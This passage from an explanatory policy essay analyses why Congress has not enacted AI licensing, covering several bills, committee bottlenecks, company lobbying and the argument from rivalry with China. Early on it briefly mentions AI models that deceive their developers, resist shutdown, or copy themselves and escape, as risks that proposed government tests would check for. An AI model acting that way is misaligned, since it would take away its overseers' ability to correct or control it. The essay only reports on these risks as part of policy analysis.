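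The bill addressed several of the objections to licensing. The office would measure how much a model increased the danger compared with what a person could do without it, so a chatbot that only repeated Wikipedia would not have failed. It could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service pay rules, which might have helped it compete with the companies for experts. The bill also limited the tests to a few kinds of weapons and cyberattacks, which gave testers an easier job than proving that a model was safe in general.

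Because of that limit, the office could not have required tests for any other risks. It could have tested for Altman's example, a model that copies itself and escapes, only by treating that as a cyber risk. The law would not have covered a model that pursued its own goals in some other way.

Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the Congress and his Senate career ended. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, where it expired. He and his colleagues could not have expected it to pass in that time, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported it.

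### Hawley and Blumenthal turned to testing

The one-page licensing framework of September 2023 never became a bill. Warren and Graham introduced a bill to license dominant online platforms, but it expired.

Blumenthal and Hawley returned to frontier models on September 29, 2025, with a proposal for mandatory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

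The department would look for a much wider range of dangers than Romney's office could have, including models that deceive their developers, resist being shut down or threaten jobs and civil liberties. It would have experts try to get around models' safeguards, then give the developer a report. A developer that had cooperated could release its model even if the tests found grave dangers.

The bill does not define "participate", so it is less clear how long a developer would have to wait. If the department decided that a developer had participated only once the tests were finished, slow testing could delay a release much as a licensing requirement would.

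The bill mentions licensing only once. It would require the secretary of energy to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The same senators had been ready to create a licensing body two years earlier, but now they wanted to collect evidence first and let a later Congress decide. They also asked for options in case superintelligence seemed likely, including nationalization, which would go far beyond licensing.

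The table compares their two proposals with the other two bills, using the Thune-Klobuchar text as introduced.

| Proposal | What it covered | Main duty before release | Could officials block a model they found dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | High-risk uses and "sophisticated" general-purpose models | Get a license | Presumably, by refusing the license |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill, 2023 | Listed uses of AI | Assess risks and certify compliance | Not because of the risk assessment |
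| Romney bill, 2024 | General-purpose and certain specialized models above 10^26 operations | Run the government's test and report the results | Yes, for weapons and cyber risks |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | All models above 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing | No |

The Romney bill gave officials more power over frontier models than the bill Thune had introduced a year before, so the retreat from licensing was not steady. But the proposals that won committee backing dealt with self-certification, voluntary standards and research, while those that imposed serious duties on frontier developers had only a few sponsors each.

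By 2025 the politics had also become less favorable. FedScoop noted in its report on the new bill that Trump was moving away from Biden's emphasis on safety. Much of that year's debate in Congress was about whether to stop the states from regulating AI. Hawley and Blumenthal had held their hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate sent their bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. At the end of 2025 the bill was still there, without a markup.

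## Is Congress unable to pass technology laws?

Most bills never get a committee vote, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill hadn't had one by the end of 2025. Perhaps what Altman asked for made little difference, because Congress rarely passes technology laws, no matter who wants them.

The official figures seem to support this. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced 12,185 measures in the first year (Congressional Record, *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2024) and 7,121 in the second (Congressional Record, *Final Resume of Congressional Activity*, 2026). Of these 19,306 measures, 2,752 were resolutions of kinds that can't become law, which leaves 16,554. The National Archives list 34 laws from the first year (*118th Congress*) and 240 from the second, for a total of 274, or about one for every 60 of those measures.

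Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) left open whether divided control of the two chambers or Republican infighting was to blame.

### One bill in 60

The average is a poor guide to a serious bill's chances. Members introduce many bills mainly to state a position. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a bill-tracking page, lists proposals in the current Congress to close the Department of Education and to abolish the Internal Revenue Service along with the income tax. Sponsors also often introduce the same bill in both the House and the Senate, which adds two bills to the official count.

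The number of laws is just as misleading. Dozens of the 240 laws from the second year only named post offices, and one made the bald eagle the national bird. But the annual defense act ran to 794 pages, about a quarter of that session's pages of law.

Large acts like this often contain what began as separate bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls these "hitchhikers" and finds that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. Members of Congress plan for this. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill included a bill from Hawley and Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms.

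A bill that party leaders support can have a far better chance than the average bill, because their support can help at many stages. Suppose there are seven: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, the Senate's vote to end debate, agreement on one text, and the president's signature. If a bill has a 70% chance at each stage (an invented figure), and the chances are independent, it has about an 8% chance of becoming law (0.7^7). If leaders' support raises the chance at each stage to 95%, also an invented figure, the bill has about a 70% chance of becoming law.

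### Where 150 AI bills stopped

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin looked at AI bills in particular. For *From Proposals to Enactment*, which they presented at the AI research conference NeurIPS in 2025, they collected 150 federal bills from Congress's public database, dating from 2017 to August 2025. They sorted the bills by subject, such as deepfakes or AI in government, and by where each one had stopped:

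| Where the bill stopped | Bills | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 | 59.3% |
| No action after introduction | 26 | 17.3% |
| Expired without action | 14 | 9.3% |
| On a House or Senate calendar | 13 | 8.7% |
| Passed | 3 | 2.0% |
| Declined | 1 | 0.7% |

Three of 150 AI bills passed, none of them about AI safety. That 2% rate is slightly higher than the rate for all bills in the 118th Congress, so by this measure AI bills don't seem to have been unusually likely to fail.

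The researchers concluded otherwise. They calculated that Congress passed or declined 4.23% of AI bills and 6.25% of all bills, a share they called the "action rate". But the four bills in their chart are only 2.7% of 150, and the chart's categories add up to 146 bills, so the 4.23% figure is hard to trust.

There are other reasons for caution. The categories overlap, since a bill that stalls in committee also expires. The bills from 2025 could still have advanced. The collection is far from complete. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 181 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023 alone. Counting only stand-alone bills also misses the AI provisions that Congress has put into spending and defense laws.

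Khan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which bills would stall, using 12 features such as the subject and the sponsor's party. They mainly found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, perhaps because a broad coalition leads to more debate. Stalling could also be the cause, since a bill that sits in committee for a year has more time to collect sponsors. The result is weak in any case, with a p-value of 0.027. The researchers said they corrected for testing many features at once, which with 12 features normally means requiring a p-value below about 0.004.

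A larger study by some of the same researchers suggests a different conclusion. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analyzed 1,419 state AI bills and found that bipartisan agreement was the decisive factor in whether a bill became law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. States enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate, although most of their bills never reached a floor vote either.

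### Committees and floor time

The NeurIPS study's most useful finding is that most bills stop in committee. AI bills face an extra difficulty there because no single committee handles the whole subject. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, for example, would have fallen under three Senate committees, because liability belongs mainly to Judiciary, export controls to Banking, and consumer protection to Commerce. The two senators worked from Judiciary, so they would have needed at least two other chairs to cooperate or accept being bypassed.

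A bill that gets out of committee then competes for floor time. The Senate was in session for about 800 hours in 2024. Opponents can force two 30-hour periods on a contested bill, which would use 7.5% of that time. At the end of the 2023–2024 Congress, 500 measures were waiting on the Senate's calendar and 285 on the House's.

Leaders therefore prefer bills that nobody will fight, and they leave many until the end of a Congress. Half of the 118th Congress's 274 laws date from December 1, 2024 or later. The current Congress has also been short of time. As of July 21, Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted only 33 days left in the year when both chambers planned to work.

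All this makes it hard to pass a large, controversial law. But Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule in 2023 and wanted to regulate AI. He could have found 60 hours for a licensing bill if somebody had written one and he had thought it could pass.

### Privacy and children's safety

Both parties have wanted a comprehensive privacy law for years. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill 53 to 2. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that it would not protect Californians as well as their own state's law did, and it never reached the House floor. Senator Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement was too weak. She helped write a new version in 2024, but House Republican leaders opposed it and the House committee canceled its markup.

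The two parties mostly agreed that people needed more privacy but disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. A licensing bill would have raised both questions, especially with Hawley as a sponsor. According to Duball, the latest House privacy bill was stuck in committee in July 2026, and neither party's senators treated the subject as an immediate priority.

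The Kids Online Safety Act got much further. Blumenthal wrote it with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have given online platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. In July 2024 the Senate passed it 91 to 3 as part of a larger package. The bill died in the House, where leaders had concerns about free speech.

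In June 2026 the House took up its own version, which requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms but has no duty of care. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate". The House passed it a week later under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 267 to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds required, according to the tally in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

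That August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version. Hagen (2026) pointed out in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that lawmakers still had to work out their differences with the House. By then the two chambers had each passed a children's safety bill, two years apart, but had not agreed on one.

The Kids Online Safety Act is the best evidence for blaming the structure of Congress. Bereaved parents had campaigned for the bill and 91 senators had voted for it, but it still wasn't law. AI licensing had less support at every stage.

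### Two laws that did pass

In April 2024, three months before that 91-3 vote, Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, its video app, or see it banned in the United States. Members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The House passed the bill 352 to 65 eight days after it was introduced.

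The Senate seemed in no hurry to pass the TikTok bill, so House leaders put a revised version into a package that also contained military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The package passed as H.R. 815, which began as a bill about emergency care for veterans. Anyone who looked up only the original TikTok bill would conclude that it had failed. Trump, rather than Congress, later postponed enforcement of the law several times.

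The TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for it, as did Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, after a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The Senate passed it without objection and the House by 409 to 2.

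Cruz had helped to block the modest AI bills of 2024, but he was willing to regulate technology companies, and even to make them act within two days, when he agreed with the purpose.

### What did they have that licensing lacked?

The table compares these two laws with the three failures. "Narrow duty" means a company can easily tell what it has to do and whether it has done it.

| Proposal | Identifiable victims | Narrow duty | New agency | Aimed at a foreign adversary | Became law |
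|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TikTok law | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Privacy bills | Not usually | No | No | No | No |
| AI licensing | Not yet | No | Yes | No | No |

Identifiable victims helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass, but the children's bill failed despite having them, and the TikTok law passed without them. The privacy and children's bills failed even though they relied mainly on the Federal Trade Commission instead of a new agency. A foreign adversary made the TikTok law easier to pass, but Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, without one.

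The narrowness of the duty is the only explanation that fits the outcome in all five cases. A platform knows whether it has removed a picture within 48 hours, and ByteDance knew whether it had sold TikTok. But a developer applying for a license would have had to show that its model was safe, and nobody had a test for that. The Kids Online Safety Act has a milder form of the same problem, because people can keep arguing about which design features cause anxiety and what a platform should have done about them.

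Five well-known cases can't prove a rule, and some narrow bills fail too. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. It resembles the TAKE IT DOWN Act in most ways, but Mollenkamp reported that the House had not taken it up by mid-November. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also passed the Senate in December 2024 and expired in the House before Congress tried again. A narrow duty seems to help a bill, but the bill still needs support from someone with power over the schedule.

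Cost to industry also matters. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for testing automated policy analysis, includes 48 real decisions on AI from 2023 to 2025, each scored for public concern and coded for cost to industry. A ban on intimate AI images without consent scored 0.85 for public concern and had a low cost. A comprehensive federal AI law scored 0.50 and had a high cost. An executive directive on AI safety also scored 0.50, but it had a medium cost and went ahead. The lower cost may be part of the reason, but a president can also act without 60 votes in the Senate.

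The TikTok law is an exception to the pattern of low costs, since ByteDance stood to lose control of a very valuable business. But the cost fell on one foreign-owned company, whose American competitors could expect to gain, whereas licensing would have imposed costs on several of the largest American companies.

### How much does this explain?

Congress's structure explains fairly well why a few holdouts could stop the modest AI bills of 2024. Under simpler rules, at least one of those bills would probably have passed.

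Congress's difficulty passing technology laws is a much weaker explanation for the lack of an AI licensing law, because Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their licensing plan as a bill. Introducing a bill requires neither a committee chair's help nor 60 votes. Blumenthal kept working on the Kids Online Safety Act for years despite the same obstacles.

Britain is a useful comparison because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants. Rishi Sunak had such a majority and had publicly endorsed the extinction statement's message. But his government preferred light regulation, so it had not required AI developers to get a license by the time it left office in July 2024.

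House Republicans also preferred light regulation, and they held the majority when Steve Scalise ruled out licensing in June 2024. A licensing bill would probably have lost an ordinary majority vote in the House even if the Senate had abolished the filibuster and no committee chair had blocked it.

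## Did the companies lobby for what they had asked for?

A licensing bill would have had a better chance with House Republicans if the companies that endorsed licensing had pushed hard for one. Blumenthal said in May 2023 that many industries claim to support rules but oppose every actual one. Congress never had a bill based on the companies' licensing proposals, so the best early evidence of how they would have treated one is how they responded to rules written by lawmakers in the European Union and California that would have bound them.

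### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act reserves strict requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, for systems it classes as "high risk". OpenAI lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of that class. Perrigo (2023) described this lobbying in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents the European Commission had released under freedom-of-information rules.

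Three OpenAI employees raised the issue with Commission officials in June 2022. That September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI also asked European lawmakers to:

- drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work;
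- exempt some minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions;
- let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same treatment, so the documents can't show how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered.

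OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the 2022 draft, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This reply doesn't contradict Perrigo's account. But OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, which weakens the charge that the company said one thing in public and another in private.

Altman's own statements were more consistent. In both the United States and Europe, he wanted roughly the same rules, strict for powerful models that did not exist yet and light for the products OpenAI was selling. In May 2023, the month he testified, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon took this back. OpenAI's request about updates is harder to reconcile with licensing. A licensing agency would sometimes have to make a company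 wait before changing its model, and OpenAI had asked Europe to let it make at least safety fixes without waiting.

### California's bill

S.B. 1047 did not require a license, so in that respect it was less strict on developers than Altman's proposal. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and the state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

OpenAI opposed the California bill. In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the main dangers, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. It also warned that state agencies would compete with federal ones for the few available experts, and that AI companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California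 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because the company's main complaint was about which government would enforce the rules.

That complaint would have been stronger if OpenAI had been backing a similar federal bill. In its letter, OpenAI named three bills it supported, on the US AI Safety Institute, researchers' access to computing power, and AI education. None would have required a developer to test a model. OpenAI did not mention Mitt Romney's framework on extreme AI risks, although the framework dealt with the same weapons. Romney had not yet turned it into a bill, so the omission doesn't prove much. But OpenAI was asking California to leave binding rules to Congress, which wasn't close to passing any.

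Google and Meta opposed the bill more bluntly. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held responsible for everything people did with them. Neither company had changed its position much. Google had opposed a new AI agency in 2023, and nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the extinction statement. The Markup also counts Microsoft among the opponents and reports that the company sent lawmakers a long letter.

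Opponents used the companies' voluntary promises as an argument against the bill. OpenAI pointed to the commitments it had made to the White House in July 2023, and so did a business coalition in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade group. Wiener answered that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make a profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the bill because he didn't trust the company to follow its own procedures once a lot of money was at stake.

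### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic treated the bill as something to rewrite. In a letter on July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it could not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could sue a company over inadequate safety measures before anyone had been hurt. It proposed a different arrangement:

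- A company training a model that cost over $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it.
- The state could penalize a company for having no plan or for lying about it.
- If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the company would share the liability.

Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed state office for overseeing frontier models and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

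A year earlier, Dario Amodei had told the Senate that the law should make models meet standards before their release, but his company now wanted penalties to come mostly after the damage. It argued that AI safety was too new for officials to know which measures worked, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product.

The argument is reasonable, and Amodei had warned the senators in 2023 that little was known about testing. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, and Anthropic itself wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

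Legislators made many of the changes and dropped the new office. On August 21, the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter signed by Amodei that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". Amodei thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He agreed with OpenAI that Congress might in theory be the best place to handle national security risks, but he doubted it would act in time, so the two companies gave Newsom opposite advice about waiting for Congress.

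Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI, also supported the bill. Fortune (2024) quoted a post in which he called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

### Altman and Smith in 2025

OpenAI's next major request was for protection from state laws. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration 15 pages of proposals, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Under the proposals, companies that voluntarily shared their models with the US AI Safety Institute would get relief from state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said companies should not "have to go through the state stuff" if they cooperated with federal reviewers.

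In 2024 OpenAI had argued that federal rules should replace state ones. Under the new proposal, cooperation with the federal government would replace state rules instead. A company that joined would have let the government examine its models, but no law would have required it to join or to follow the government's advice. That August, OpenAI (2025) similarly asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

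On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official record, 2025).

He said that the best AI models need computing power, good algorithms and data. If the United States restricted any of these more than other countries did, he said, American products would fall behind and people would use foreign ones. The country would lose the influence that comes from the world depending on its technology. He was also nervous about the government setting standards too early, though he didn't mind it adopting standards that the industry had already worked out. In 2023 he had wanted an agency to enforce safety standards.

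Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". When Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said it could be helpful but wasn't needed.

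A license is a form of prior approval, so Altman's answer is hard to read as anything but a withdrawal of his earlier request. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, called it "a notable shift in posture" for some of the industry's leaders. Altman's supporters could say that Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system, while the 2023 proposal covered only a few future models, but Altman did not draw that distinction himself.

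Brad Smith's reversal was clearer. In September 2023 the Microsoft president had supported licensing without limiting it to some future AGI. Now he told Cruz, "we have to be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", because they would slow innovation.

After these answers, Cruz could cite OpenAI and Microsoft as opponents of a license, and senators who wanted one could no longer claim their support. The answers did not defeat a bill; Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the committee, even among the Democrats, was proposing European-style preapproval.

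The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that favors light regulation, suggests that the companies' position changed partly in response to Trump's return and his emphasis on American dominance in AI. OpenAI also wanted more help from the federal government by then. It was building a $500 billion network of data centers, and Fortune (2025) reported that, the day before the hearing, the company had announced plans to expand the project abroad.

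Trump's return can't explain everything. OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 while Biden was president, in a letter that praised his executive order.

### What spending can show

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which had not called for licensing, spent about $24 million in 2024, though much of that went to other issues, such as privacy and children's safety.

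These figures come from reports that companies must file with Congress. Companies have to list the issues and bills their lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so a company lobbying for licensing could file the same report as one lobbying against it. The reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where OpenAI fought S.B. 1047. The totals show that AI companies were taking more interest in Washington, but not what they wanted from it.

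Money spent on elections is a little easier to interpret, because the candidates have known positions. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future spent well over $1 million to stop the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law from winning a US House seat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the network. In 2023 he had helped write the company's call for an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Other super PACs, backed by Meta and Google, spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

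Anthropic, by contrast, announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

Brockman's donations are not OpenAI policy, and spending doesn't prove that anyone changed a vote. A campaign against one sponsor may still discourage other legislators from writing similar bills. But Leading the Future started only in August 2025, so it can't explain why Congress passed no AI licensing law in 2023 or 2024.

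Companies can also influence policy without spending much. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how the industry might capture AI regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. These interviews record experts' beliefs and don't measure companies' actual influence. Altman's two Senate appearances, which didn't require a large lobbying budget, are good examples of agenda-setting. He helped make licensing a serious proposal in 2023 and helped make it look extreme in 2025.

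### OpenAI turned to the states

OpenAI changed course again in 2026. After warning for two years about a patchwork of state laws, it began asking large states to pass matching laws. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". If enough big states have the same rules, companies will in effect have a national standard even if Congress does nothing.

Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the industry's success with privacy, where lobbyists helped to get nearly identical laws through many state legislatures while Congress was stuck. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, because people could not sue over violations. Lehane also said OpenAI had engaged with states such as California and New York because he thought they would regulate, and the question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt.

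Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that had cosponsored S.B. 1047, said OpenAI had worked to weaken that bill, as well as the California law that followed it and New York's law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had outsized influence on the governor's decisions. But Calvin was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that required outside audits, because he had expected the company to push for a version without them.

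Audits were one of the three parts of Altman's 2023 plan, so OpenAI was now supporting something he had asked for. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI went further and called for a federal law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most capable models (OpenAI, 2026). Once such a law was in place, it wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

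In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that federal testing could help prevent harm, whereas the alternative was to rely mainly on accountability afterward. Two years earlier, Anthropic had urged California to take nearly the opposite approach. Lehane also warned states against running their own highly technical reviews or taking on major national security risks.

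Mandatory evaluation would require more of companies than the voluntary sharing OpenAI proposed in March 2025, but less than Altman requested in 2023, when he said a model should have to pass its tests before release. The 2026 agenda did not ask for an official who could refuse permission to release a model.

| Company | Request to Congress in 2023 | Position on S.B. 1047 in 2024 | Later position |
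|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License for future models | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Against prior approval in 2025; for mandatory evaluations and audits in 2026 |
| Microsoft | License for advanced models and high-risk uses | Opposed | Against prior approval in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Tests that models must pass | Cautiously favorable after changes | Supports state transparency laws and a federal standard |
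| Google | Rules from existing agencies | Opposed | Backed super PAC spending in California races |
| Meta | No request at the hearings | Opposed | Backed super PAC spending in California races |

### Did they ever want a binding law?

One explanation for this record is that the companies never wanted a law that would bind them. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, an April 2026 article, points out that the companies can propose sweeping policies that are unlikely to pass "and still claim they warned Washington". That was an advantage for them, but it doesn't show that they planned it. The explanation also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic gave a favorable verdict on a California bill that would have increased its liability, or why OpenAI eventually supported mandatory audits when it could have asked Illinois to copy the weaker laws of other states.

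The documents better support the view that the companies would accept a law on their own terms. OpenAI wanted one set of rules for the whole country and little new liability. Anthropic wanted freedom to write its own safety plan and was willing to accept liability if the plan failed. Both preferred duties close to what they already did. Anthropic told California that the safety plans in S.B. 1047 resembled policies that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily. This preference can be reasonable, because a rule based on existing practice is easier to write and less likely to require something impossible. But such a rule leaves out the main feature of a license, an outsider's power to refuse permission.

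Changing circumstances help explain when the companies changed their positions. Altman and Smith rejected prior approval after Trump returned to office, and OpenAI embraced state laws once it expected the largest states to regulate anyway. The companies' reasons for caution about regulation may also have grown stronger as Chinese models improved. But OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels before these changes, so it already preferred light rules on existing products.

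The companies asking for regulation may also have been outnumbered by those that weren't. Many firms that had never asked for a license fought S.B. 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", even though it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. The industry was divided, but OpenAI also opposed the bill, so this explanation fits Anthropic better.

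The companies' lobbying only partly explains why there is no federal statute. It helps explain why licensing lost its best-known supporters, but not why the bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law failed, since OpenAI had endorsed that bill. Cantwell told the May 2025 hearing that this bill and six others had stalled at the end of 2024 because Cruz wasn't ready to negotiate. Cruz had just complained about proposals for federal testing and guidance, saying that "many in the industry foolishly have supported such paternalism."

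## How did rivalry with China and the fight over state laws change the terms?

Cruz also opposed prior approval because he thought it would help China. At the May 2025 hearing he said that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style rules would only burden American developers.

Congress had heard versions of this argument since 2023, when Altman and Graham both raised the problem of China but still favored a license. By June 2024, when Scalise used it against the Senate's roadmap, it had become a reason to avoid any new rules.

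In 2025 Republican leaders began using the China argument against state laws as well. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that letting 50 states regulate AI had national security implications. In November Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless the United States had one federal standard. In June 2026 Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" for the same reason, but she was supporting a federal bill to regulate AI developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The China argument can therefore support a federal law, as long as that law replaces state laws and doesn't delay American models for long.

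### What would a delay cost?

Suppose the best Chinese developer is eight months behind the best American one (an invented figure), and a US license takes ten months, about as long as the FDA needed for a standard drug application in 2018. If the American company finishes its model in January, it can't release it until November. The Chinese company finishes an equally good model in September and releases it immediately, two months before the American one.

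Businesses abroad might build their products on the Chinese model and never switch. The United States would then lose sales and some influence over how the world uses AI. If the Chinese company also let people download the model, criminals could get the dangerous abilities that American regulators were still checking for. This version of the argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if the license works perfectly on every American model.

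But this depends heavily on how long the delay is. With a two-month review, the American company would still be six months ahead. A developer waiting for a license to release one model could also train the next, whereas requiring a license to train could slow the research itself. Rules that don't hold up a release, such as a duty to report accidents, would take far less time than either kind of license.

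Chinese companies also face regulation. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments, which focus heavily on political content, for many chatbots offered to its public. Those assessments may do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they mean that American companies under a licensing law would be competing with Chinese companies that also face limits on what they can release.

### Chips, exemptions and treaties

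One reply is that the United States can instead protect its lead by restricting exports of the chips China needs to train advanced models, as it has done since October 2022. If the restrictions stretched the lead in the example from eight months to fourteen, an American company could wait ten months for a license and still release its model four months before its rival.

Export limits work less well when developers find ways to train good models with less computing, and a president can loosen the limits. On December 8, 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which were more powerful than those it had been allowed to sell to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, it is hard to see why requiring a company to publish a safety plan would help China more than selling China advanced chips.

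Another reply is to regulate only the few companies at the frontier. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, used it in July 2026 to defend a bill that he said covered only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That should reassure startups, but it does much less for someone worried about China, because the companies it covers are the ones keeping America ahead.

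An international agreement could address the worry by slowing both countries. Altman called for global rules in 2023. By August 2026, the Trump administration was planning a September summit on AI risk and safety with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026). The Associated Press reported that September that each country saw the other as the problem and that any agreements might be superficial. A treaty would also need a way to check that both sides were obeying it. Until such a treaty exists, a senator can reasonably doubt that China would match an American licensing requirement.

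### The moratorium vote

The first big fight over preemption was about a proposal to suspend state AI laws without setting a federal safety standard. In May 2025 the House added a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced AI laws would have risked losing federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

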